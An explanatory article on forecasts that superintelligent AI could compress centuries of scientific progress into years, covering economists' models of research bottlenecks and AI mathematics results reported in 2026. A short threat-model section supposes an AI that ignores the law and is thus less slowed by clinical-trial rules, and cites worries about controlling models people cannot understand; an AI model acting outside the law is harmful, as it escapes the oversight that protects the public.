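# What superintelligent research could achieve: a thousand years of progress in a short time

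## What "a thousand years of progress" means

Several leading developers of artificial intelligence expect machines to take over much of scientific research and do it far faster than people can. In the boldest version, a century or even ten centuries of scientific and technical progress would take a few years or less. By then the machines would be superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. The acceleration has begun in mathematics but is mostly a projection in medicine, manufacturing and weapons.

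The best-known recent figure comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who spoke on a podcast that the investment firm a16z released on 6 December 2026. *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports him saying that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. His quoted words are less definite. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him saying that people lack a strong intuition about how quickly models much smarter than themselves would work: "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". The thousand years came from one of the two hosts, who, according to the edited Chinese transcript *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026), asked how society should absorb a thousand years of invention squeezed into one. Altman picked up the number in his answer,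 so the range seems to reflect his uncertainty more than a forecast.

Altman also named limits. EconoTimes reported that computing power is the bottleneck, though he expects new data centres to ease it, and that institutions may not absorb advances as quickly as machines produce them. A drug candidate that AI finds within weeks would still have to go through trials, production and regulatory approval before it reached a patient. Altman told the hosts that he had no strong sense of how much research slows down once it depends on data from the physical world, and that experts had given him very different predictions.

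### Where the figure comes from

The arithmetic behind such numbers is older than the current AI industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set it out in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He started from the slowness of biological hardware. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres per second, roughly half a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky saw nothing in physics to prevent a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. The rest is division:

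- A year lasts 365.25 × 24 × 3,600 ≈ 31.6 million seconds.
- A mind running a million times as fast gets through a year of thinking in 31.6 million ÷ 1 million ≈ 31.6 seconds.
- A thousand such years take about 31,600 seconds, and 31,600 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8.8 hours.

For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, a year of thought takes 31 seconds and a millennium takes under nine hours. Yudkowsky thought such a mind would still have to develop machinery that can act on the world as fast as it thinks, and he did not infer that it would make a thousand years of discoveries in those nine hours.

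In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied the same multiplier instead to an emulation, a human mind copied in detail onto a computer. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom added that the outside world would seem to such a mind to run in slow motion, with a dropped teacup taking hours to reach the carpet, so it would prefer to work with digital objects.

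By 2024 the subject had changed again, from work to results. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. A year of progress here means the advance a field would make in one year at its recent, human pace, and the speed-up is the number of such years that fit into one calendar year. Amodei's prediction is therefore a tenfold speed-up, compared with Altman's range of 100 to 1,000. Amodei rejected the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within seconds or days.

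| Who | Claim | What goes faster | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | A year in 31 seconds | The thinking of one mind | 1,000,000 |
| Bostrom (2014) | A millennium in one working day | The intellectual work of one mind | 1,000,000 |
| Amodei (2024) | 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10 | Progress in biology | About 10 |
| Altman (2026), as EconoTimes reported him | 100 to 1,000 years in one | Scientific progress in general | 100 to 1,000 |

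A thousand years of progress at the pace of the 2020s would be a far larger step than the one from 1026 to 2026, because hardly anyone did research for a living for most of that period. Progress could also speed up more in some fields than in others. Mathematicians could in principle prove a century's worth of theorems in a year when medicine advances by two or three years, so a speed-up means little unless it is tied to a particular field.

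### Thinking, effort and progress

The claims in the table are about three different quantities. Thinking time is the clock hours a single mind spends thinking, multiplied by how fast it runs. Research effort is the total thinking that goes into research, counted in human researchers or their equivalent. Progress is what the field gains from that effort.

A clinical trial shows how years of thinking and researcher-years of effort can differ from medical progress. Sanders notes that in September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in a trial of rentosertib, a drug it created with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease. The trial is planned to include 320 patients over 52 weeks. Suppose a million copies of a machine researcher, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, wait for the result. Each copy would do about a hundred years of thinking, and together they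 would supply about 100 million researcher-years of effort. But on the question of whether the drug helps patients, medicine would advance by one trial, the same as if no copies had been waiting.

While they wait, the copies could design the next ten drugs, or search old records for an early sign in the blood that predicts a patient's condition a year later, which would make the next trial shorter. That work would count as progress too, but how much progress a given amount of effort produces depends on the field and on what the work has to wait for. Economists have built models to estimate this. Altman describes the mismatch more loosely in a second transcript of the podcast, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), saying that machines develop on "machine time" while people can only run on "human time".

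### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's book names three ways a machine can exceed human researchers. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group or system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the gap between it and us to the gap between us and elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees.

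Speed helps most when each thought depends on the one before it, as in a long derivation, where extra copies do little. Copies help when a problem splits into parts, so that ten thousand researchers can each try a different approach. A human scientist takes decades to raise and train, but a developer who has trained one model can run as many copies as the available computers will hold. Altman argues that copies also make better colleagues. In 凤凰网's highlights from the podcast, he describes swarms of 10,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that need no leader, do not care who gets the credit and drop an idea as soon as a better one turns up.

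Altman would rather have many AIs than a single superintelligence. Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) is an interview with him by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛*, from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026), summarises his position as wanting a trillion AIs slightly above human level instead of one super-AI. It also reports that OpenAI spent about $10 million on computing for one proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, to test how far many agents working together could go. At that price, computing power limits the number of copies well before the problems run out, which fits the bottleneck Altman named.

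Quality is the hardest of the three to quantify. A million competent physicists working in 1900 might have found general relativity sooner than Einstein did, or they might have spent the time refining theories of the ether. Nobody knows how many of them would equal one Einstein, so counting research effort in human equivalents works tolerably for speed and number but not for quality. Quality also worries Altman. On the a16z podcast, he proposed limiting how intelligent models may become relative to people because, as Sanders quotes him, "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control". He did not think the limit had to be permanent, since people may get smarter too.

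Amodei's essay combines all three in what he calls powerful AI. His definition has these parts:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
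- It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment, robots and other tools through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei calls the whole "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At the low end, one million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people. UNESCO's *Science Report* of 2021 put the number of researchers worldwide at about 8.9 million in full-time equivalents. At the high end, several million copies working at a hundred times human speed would supply dozens of times the world's present research effort, without counting any difference in quality.

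### Five things that hold intelligence back

Amodei expects only a tenfold speed-up in biology because he thinks five factors limit the gains from added intelligence. He borrows an approach from economics, asking how much one more unit of intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. Similarly, a farmer who doubles the workforce without adding land does not double the harvest.

The first limit on research is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. So a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten.

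Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are also intrinsically too complex to predict far ahead. The standard example is the three-body problem, the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity. This motion is generally chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting positions grows until the forecast is useless. Even a vastly better mind could predict it only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

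The fourth factor is human constraints. The law requires clinical trials, people change their habits slowly, and governments take time to act. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fear reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, though the technologies worked. Altman's worry about institutions also falls under this factor.

The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. But in 凤凰网's transcript, Altman expects that most things consistent with the laws of physics will turn out to be possible, and that the laws themselves may allow more than physicists now think.

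Amodei's five factors don't include computing power, which Altman put at the centre. The two lists are compatible, because a shortage of computers limits how much research effort the machines can supply, while Amodei's factors limit how much progress that effort produces. More data centres would relieve the shortage but would not make the three-body problem any easier.

Amodei also points out that some of the five limits loosen over time. Intelligence can design experiments in a dish to replace ones that once required live animals, help build the larger accelerator, and improve clinical trials or make some of them unnecessary. It cannot loosen the limits set by chaos and the speed of light. If he is right, the speed-up in a field such as biology could start low, while researchers wait on old equipment and procedures, and rise as new ones replace them. Amodei does not measure any of the five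 limits, however, and his tenfold figure is an informed guess at their combined effect.

### Why speed enters a threat model

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what means, and what stands in the way. Computer security engineers use the term, but the idea also applies to a jeweller's safe. The burglar is the actor, the drill is the means, and the obstacles are the steel door and the guard who answers the alarm. Manufacturers rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools, because the door only has to hold until the guard arrives. If the burglar gets a drill that cuts ten times as fast, the door no longer holds long enough, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

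Faster research changes a threat model in a similar way, by making capabilities available that planners had expected to be decades away. It can also strengthen the obstacles, since defenders do research too, but many obstacles depend on people noticing a danger, agreeing on a response and carrying it out, which takes months or years. If research speeds up tenfold, a law that needs two years to pass takes effect after twenty years of progress. If it speeds up a hundredfold, the law takes effect after two hundred. One of the a16z hosts said, in 凤凰网's transcript, that every technology since fire has had its bad side, but until now people had time to soften it. His co-host Ben Horowitz called encryption the early warning, because replacing the old systems is manageable with enough time but dangerous if someone breaks them before the replacements are in place.

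Faster research also widens the lead of one developer over another. If two rivals both advance at a hundred times the human pace and one is a month behind, the gap between them is 100 ÷ 12, or about eight years of progress at the human pace. At a thousand times the human pace, the gap is more than eighty years. Military planners and regulators are used to treating a rival's lead of a few weeks as negligible, but at these rates it would not be.

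The five factors also limit some actors less than others. Amodei wrote his list with an aligned AI in mind, one whose aims fit those of the people it serves, and he expected it to respect the law and avoid harming people or disrupting society. Clinical-trial rules slow a company that wants to sell a medicine much more than they slow a group or an AI that ignores the law. But even that group or AI would have to wait for cells to grow, data to come in and factories to deliver.

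## How much progress more research effort buys

Economists relate research effort to progress with an *idea production function*, a formula that calculates the rate of progress from the number of researchers and the current state of knowledge. If that rate were proportional to effort, a thousand times as many researchers would make a thousand years of progress in one year. In practice, the extra researchers would add much less, and two published models give different answers for how much less once machines do most of the thinking.

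### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises the article as finding that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at roughly the same rate throughout. A researcher in 2020 therefore added about a twentieth as much to the growth rate as one in 1930.

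Estimates for single fields show a steeper decline. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a Brookings Institution paper, AI researcher Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu write that Bloom's team found falling research productivity in computing, chips, agriculture and medicine, with an overall decline of 8 to 10% a year. A 20-fold fall over 90 years is only about 3% a year, so the size of the effect is uncertain even where its direction is clear.

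One explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, gives another in a talk the San Francisco Fed published as *AI in Research & Development* (2026). Knowledge keeps growing, but a person can master only so much of it, so each researcher covers a smaller part of the field. He cites a study that found papers and patents had less impact the further their authors had moved from their specialty. This drop in impact was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

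The second explanation matters for machines, because a model trained on most of the scientific literature does not have to specialise in the same way. If narrow expertise causes much of the slowdown, estimates based on human researchers are too low for AI, but a shortage of easy ideas would slow machines too.

### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, write that in early 2025 the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing hardware available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let the number of AI workers at a fixed level of ability grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

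MacAskill and Moorhouse describe machine effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, which compares a yearly increase of 2,400% with one of 4%. Continuous rates are a better comparison for compound growth. A 25-fold rise in a year is a continuous rate of 3.22 (the natural logarithm of 25), compared with 0.04 for human effort, so the ratio is about 80. This smaller ratio determines progress in their model.

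While AI contributes only a little research effort, its growth hardly changes the total. Once AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, total effort grows at nearly the same rate as AI effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would likely reach that point within two decades of 2025, and possibly well within one.

Their formula for what this effort buys is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

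Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- **λ measures duplication.** Researchers who work at the same time often repeat one another's work. With λ = 3/4, the value in the paper, a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up progress only about 30-fold.
- **β measures how much harder ideas become.** With β = 2.4, each doubling of the technology level means that the same effort produces growth about five times as slow.

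With these values, research effort that grows 4% a year produces productivity growth of 0.75 × 0.04 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, close to the historical rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse count this much growth as one year of progress.

They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need research effort to rise 600-fold or more. If effort first jumped 21.5-fold, progress would immediately be ten times as fast, and effort would then have to grow 40% a year to keep that pace, for a total rise of about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4^10). Without the initial jump, effort would have to double every year, a rise of about a thousandfold over the decade.

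Both of their scenarios for the decade after parity easily exceed this. In the conservative one, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or 10 million-fold in ten years, which they say would produce more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive one, AI speeds up its own improvement, and research effort grows 25-fold a year, reaching 10^14 times its starting level.

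### What a thousand years would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse did not calculate how much research effort a thousand years of progress would require. The figures below extend their formula to that case.

The simplest version ignores duplication, so λ = 1. Then A^β rises in proportion to the total effort spent, and two paths to the same level of technology can be compared by adding up effort. Let Y be the years of progress, T the calendar years, g the normal growth rate of effort and h the accelerated one. Setting the two paths equal gives:

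e^(gY) = 1 + (g/h)(e^(hT) − 1)

The parameter β has dropped out, because it slows both paths alike. For the conservative scenario, the steps are:

- Effort grows 10^7-fold in ten years, so h = ln(10^7) ÷ 10 ≈ 1.61.
- With g = 0.04, g/h ≈ 0.0248.
- The right-hand side is about 0.0248 × 10^7 ≈ 248,000.
- Its natural logarithm is 12.42, and Y = 12.42 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 310 years.

With duplication included, gY becomes λgY and hT becomes λhT, and the results change only slightly.

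| Rise in effort over ten years | Growth per year | Years of progress, λ = 1 | Years of progress, λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 (conservative) | 5-fold | 310 | 280 |
| 10^14 (aggressive) | 25-fold | 700 | 660 |
| 2.6 × 10^19 | 88-fold | 1,000 | 960 |
| 1.3 × 10^20 | 103-fold | 1,040 | 1,000 |

The paper's figure of "more than 300 years" assumes λ = 3/4, for which the table gives 280 years. The difference seems to come from the method, since calculating in yearly steps gives a little over 300 years, while assuming smooth growth gives 280.

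Making a thousand years of progress in a decade therefore requires research effort to rise about 10^19-fold, some 260,000 times more than in the aggressive scenario. Each further tenfold rise in effort adds only about 55 years of progress. Human research effort, growing at 4% a year, takes 58 years to grow tenfold, so a tenfold rise in machine effort only matches what human growth would have achieved in that time. Altman's range of 100 to 1,000 years of progress in a single year would require even faster growth. Effort would have to rise about 13,000-fold within the year at the low end and about 3 × 10^20-fold at the high end.

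These results depend heavily on what counts as a year of progress. In this model, it is a year in which the research workforce also grows by 4%. After a thousand such years, the workforce would be 2 × 10^17 times its present size and productivity would be about 250,000 times as high. No human population could supply that many researchers, so people could never have made a thousand years of progress at the recent pace by themselves.

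Suppose instead that a year of progress means one year's work by today's researchers, with no growth in their number. They would advance ever more slowly as ideas became harder to find, and after a thousand years they would have made only about 93 years of progress by the first measure. Machines could match that in a decade if research effort rose about 650-fold. A prediction of a millennium of progress in ten years could therefore mean a 650-fold rise in effort or a 10^19-fold rise, depending on the measure.

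In case a century of progress in a decade proves too low an estimate, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a comparison with the past millennium, which produced the printing press, calculus, the steam engine and the scientific method. Because so few researchers were at work, that millennium brought far less progress than the thousand years in the table.

The result also depends on the shape of the formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with the objection that some experiments have to run one after another. Extra researchers would first take on the work that can run in parallel, and eventually they could do little except wait for those experiments to finish. To represent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the growth rate depend on the logarithm of effort instead of a power of it. A 10 million-fold rise in effort then lifts growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%,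 a 13-fold speed-up.

If effort climbs steadily to that level, the decade yields about 70 years of progress. A thousand years would require effort to rise by a factor of about 10^115, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Even without the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which this version leaves out, a modest change in how researchers get in one another's way is enough to make a thousand years of progress impossible rather than just distant.

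### Research as a set of tasks

Machines can think while they wait for an experiment, but somebody or something still has to run it. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds his model around this problem. He treats research as a large set of tasks and describes the effect of AI with three quantities:

- The *automation share* is the fraction of research tasks that machines do. "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.
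- *Machine productivity* is how much the machines get done at those tasks, averaged over all of them.
- The *bottleneck parameter*, θ, measures how far a surplus at one task can make up for a shortage at another.

The last of these, θ, determines which kind of average combines the tasks' outputs. If two tasks each start with an output of 1 and the first rises to a million, the result depends on θ. With θ = 1, the tasks can replace each other, and the result is their ordinary average, about 500,000. With θ = 0, it is the geometric mean, 1,000. With θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays below 2 however much the first task improves.

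Jones mostly uses θ = −1 and assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs take a third of research spending, because American and OECD statistics give labour about two thirds. Under these assumptions, if machines became infinitely good at everything they now do in research, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold. The machine tasks account for a third of what holds research back, so removing that constraint speeds research up by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. The money that went on machines can then pay for more human work, which multiplies the speed by another 1.5.

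Even this estimate favours AI, because much of that third is spent on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence would speed up progress 1.44-fold. If machines already do half of all research tasks, as Jones assumes, extending machines of today's quality to the rest would also speed up progress just 2.25-fold.

The large gains appear when machines become both better and more widely useful. For infinitely good machines, the speed-up at θ = −1 is:

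(2ρ/3)^(−2)

where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. If machines take over a quarter of those tasks, ρ is 0.75 and research goes four times as fast. If they take over 90%, ρ is 0.1 and the speed-up is 225. A thousandfold speed-up needs 2ρ/3 to equal 1/√1,000, or 0.0316, so ρ can be no more than 4.7%. If machines do half of all research tasks today, they would then have to do almost 98%.

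The same calculation for other bottlenecks, using Jones's general formula, shows how much depends on θ:

| Initial speed-up | Human tasks people can keep, θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 70% | 47% | 32% |
| 100-fold | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| 1,000-fold | 15% | 4.7% | 1.5% |

For a thousandfold speed-up, machines would have to be about 17,000 times as productive as today's if people kept 4% of their tasks, but only about 440 times as productive if people kept none. Automating the last few per cent of tasks therefore matters more than making the machines cleverer, which is also Jones's main conclusion. He applies it to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", arguing that millions of geniuses would speed up progress less than tenfold if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

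His model describes a laboratory that can hire as many people as it can afford at the going wage. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but the world has a limited number of researchers. If that number is fixed, the speed-up becomes 1.5/ρ². Automating 90% of human tasks then gives a 150-fold speed-up instead of 225-fold, and a thousandfold speed-up requires ρ below 3.9%.

More importantly, all these multiples apply only at the moment the machines arrive. Jones expects the effect to shrink afterwards for outcomes such as economic growth, because ideas become harder to find. Under the earlier formula, if research effort immediately rose to a thousand times today's level and stayed there, the first year would bring about 93 years of progress at the normal pace, and the first decade as a whole about 150.

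### Evidence for the bottlenecks

Jones's most direct evidence for θ is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They compared scientific and technical teams with different members and estimated how each team's results depended on who was in it. They found that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they studied, and about −1 in the typical field. This is good evidence that a brilliant colleague only partly makes up for a weak one. But the study measured the effect of replacing one person with another, while the AI scenarios multiply thinking by millions, so it is much weaker evidence about the effect of adding 10 million copies of a brilliant colleague.

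Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. If a program spends half its time on a step that cannot be made faster, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. Jones gives the example of inverting the matrix behind a single large regression in his own work, which would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up to match. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made one important step of drug design vastly faster but has done little for drug design as a whole.

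These examples support a low θ for tools that do one task. A system that could do most of the tasks would be different, although Jones's model represents this as a lower ρ, with θ unchanged. Jones also notes that new tools create new human tasks, which works against automation. In particle physics, for example, computers took over enormous calculations, but people kept a large share of the important work.

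Kording and Marinescu apply the same idea to the whole economy. They divide production into physical work, which changes the world, and intelligence, which makes that work more effective. A better recipe improves a meal, for example, but it cannot feed more people than the kitchen can serve. In their model, if physical work and intelligence are complements (θ below zero), output levels off as intelligence increases, which they call *intelligence saturation*. If the two are substitutes (θ above zero), output grows without limit.

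Kording and Marinescu's baseline corresponds to θ of about −0.67. With equal weights for physical work and intelligence, an unlimited supply of intelligence would raise output at most 2.8-fold. But they acknowledge that nobody has measured θ directly. They borrow it from studies of how easily manufacturers replace workers with machinery, because they think machinery resembles physical input and workers resemble intelligence.

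As evidence, they note that information technology added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing improved exponentially. They also cite a 2024 survey in which people who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time. The models available then were much weaker than those of 2026.

The larger problem for the thousand-year question is that their simulations hold technology fixed. They show how much perfect management could improve today's factories, hospitals and kitchens, but a thousand years of research would replace them. The saturation in the simulations is therefore stronger evidence of limits on using existing tools than of limits on inventing new ones.

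### Where the models part

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse account for laboratories and equipment by splitting research effort into thinking and physical inputs. They raise thinking to the power 0.7 and physical inputs to the power 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in American data, and multiply the two. This is a weighted geometric mean, or θ = 0. Under this formula, progress takes more thinking time when equipment is short, but it never stops.

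Applying both assumptions to the same case shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose that thinking increases 10 million-fold over a decade, physical inputs do not grow at all, and duplication is ignored:

- **With θ = 0**, effective research effort rises by (10^7)^0.7, or about 79,000-fold. The decade brings about 200 years of progress.
- **With θ = −1**, effective research effort can rise by no more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3-fold. The decade brings at most 21 years of progress.

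Both cases assume the same amount of thinking and the same rate at which ideas become harder to find, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from θ, the degree to which abundant thinking can substitute for scarce equipment, experiments and human work. With θ = 0, a thousand years of progress in a decade is conceivable, but thinking would have to increase by about 10^28. With θ = −1, it is impossible as long as any sizeable part of research stays at its present scale. The value of θ matters less if machines can take over that part too, because then all of research can grow.

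In one of their three replies to the argument from bottlenecks, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they expect robots eventually to do the physical work, which would bring ρ close to zero. That would also remove the bottleneck in Jones's model, so this reply is a forecast about robots.

They also expect abundant thinking to improve the experiments themselves. If equipment is scarce, it is worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research on designing each experiment and analysing its results. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data or replace some experiments with simulations. Replacing experiments is plausible in chemistry or materials science, where simulations rest on well-tested physics, but less plausible in fields where nobody yet has the data to build a good simulation.

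The investor Clifford Sosin argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but "doesn't produce new facts". Noah Smith, an economics writer, quotes him in the newsletter Noahpinion (2026) and answers that machines can also collect facts on a scale that people cannot. For example, the German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip factories with techniques that are spread across its workforce and that nobody has written down. If sensors recorded everything such workers did, an AI could try out thousands of small improvements. This capacity to handle data would speed up industrial research even if greater intelligence brought diminishing returns.

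The remaining reply is that overall progress is an average over fields, so the slowest field does not determine the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy sciences could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. Jones expects the slowest fields to limit overall progress, because the economy depends on many things at once. Similarly, a long and healthy life requires progress against cancer, heart disease and dementia, and a cure for one leaves the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede the point in a footnote, noting that a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did.

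Benjamin Jones has the better argument about living standards, which depend most on the slow fields, but one fast field may be enough to create danger. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that what he calls weak links delay the benefits of AI until machines have taken over the vast majority of them, but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can be very harmful. His example is an AI that excels only at software engineering, which someone could misuse to attack the financial system.

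Forecasts for the whole economy are divided in the same way. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026) reports that Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation. When they used the same model to simulate the future, they projected output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Coey thinks economists and AI developers disagree largely because they differ on whether bottlenecks are serious constraints. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws a similarly cautious conclusion from Jones's work.

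In their fastest scenario, every kind of automation improves at the pace of computer chips, and the economy is growing 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's critique, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts at least 30%, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation. That part of the dispute is about ρ and its timing, which events will settle sooner than the value of θ.

Researchers could also measure the automation share and θ separately for each field. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, broken down into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system completed 21% of the work. Researchers could use a test like this to estimate the automation share, and they could estimate θ by varying the effort put into each task. Jones expects the results to differ widely between fields. Superintelligence could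 enormously increase progress in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is thinking, but the gain may be modest in drug development and particle physics.

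## Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026

By the end of 2026, AI had sped up research most clearly in mathematics, one of the fields where Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains. Between August and December, AI systems solved or helped solve a series of famous problems, most of them decades old and one 167 years old. A VentureBeat headline, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), implied a speed-up far greater than Jones's model allows for science as a whole.

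### Five months of results

Several of the results concern the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s above 1, it is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and a standard method extends it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some "trivial" zeros that mathematicians fully understand, these points all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line down the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of them do. The previous record was 41.6%.

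The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted this as the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each. In the same week, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released blow-up proofs for related equations in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. On 20 November they proved blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no external force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's.

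OpenAI released 377 more results on 6 October. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the most important was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip.

On 26 October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of n statements, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The goal is to determine whether any of the 2^n combinations of true and false satisfies every condition. The hypothesis was that every method for doing this takes time that grows exponentially with n, but OpenAI's AI found one whose time grows more slowly. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that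 an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on November 20, and proofs that VP and VNP are different followed three days later. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials, which are expressions that combine variables by addition and multiplication. Polynomials in VP have a short recipe for computing them. VNP also contains polynomials such as the permanent, which for a 20-by-20 table of numbers is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that some polynomials in VNP have no short recipe. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate computer-checked proofs of his conjecture almost simultaneously.

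The invariant subspace problem followed on 2 December. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space that quantum mechanics uses, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, as the rotation of a globe does with its axis. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, a five-page paper signed by Claude constructs an operator that does not.

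### How Claude raised the zeta bound

The August result began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, but none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude that each took on part of the work. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement like "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, or roughly 23 million words.

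The attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed, but it combined existing work in a new way. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced, which worked only if the hypothesis was true. More recent papers removed that assumption. Claude combined these papers with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

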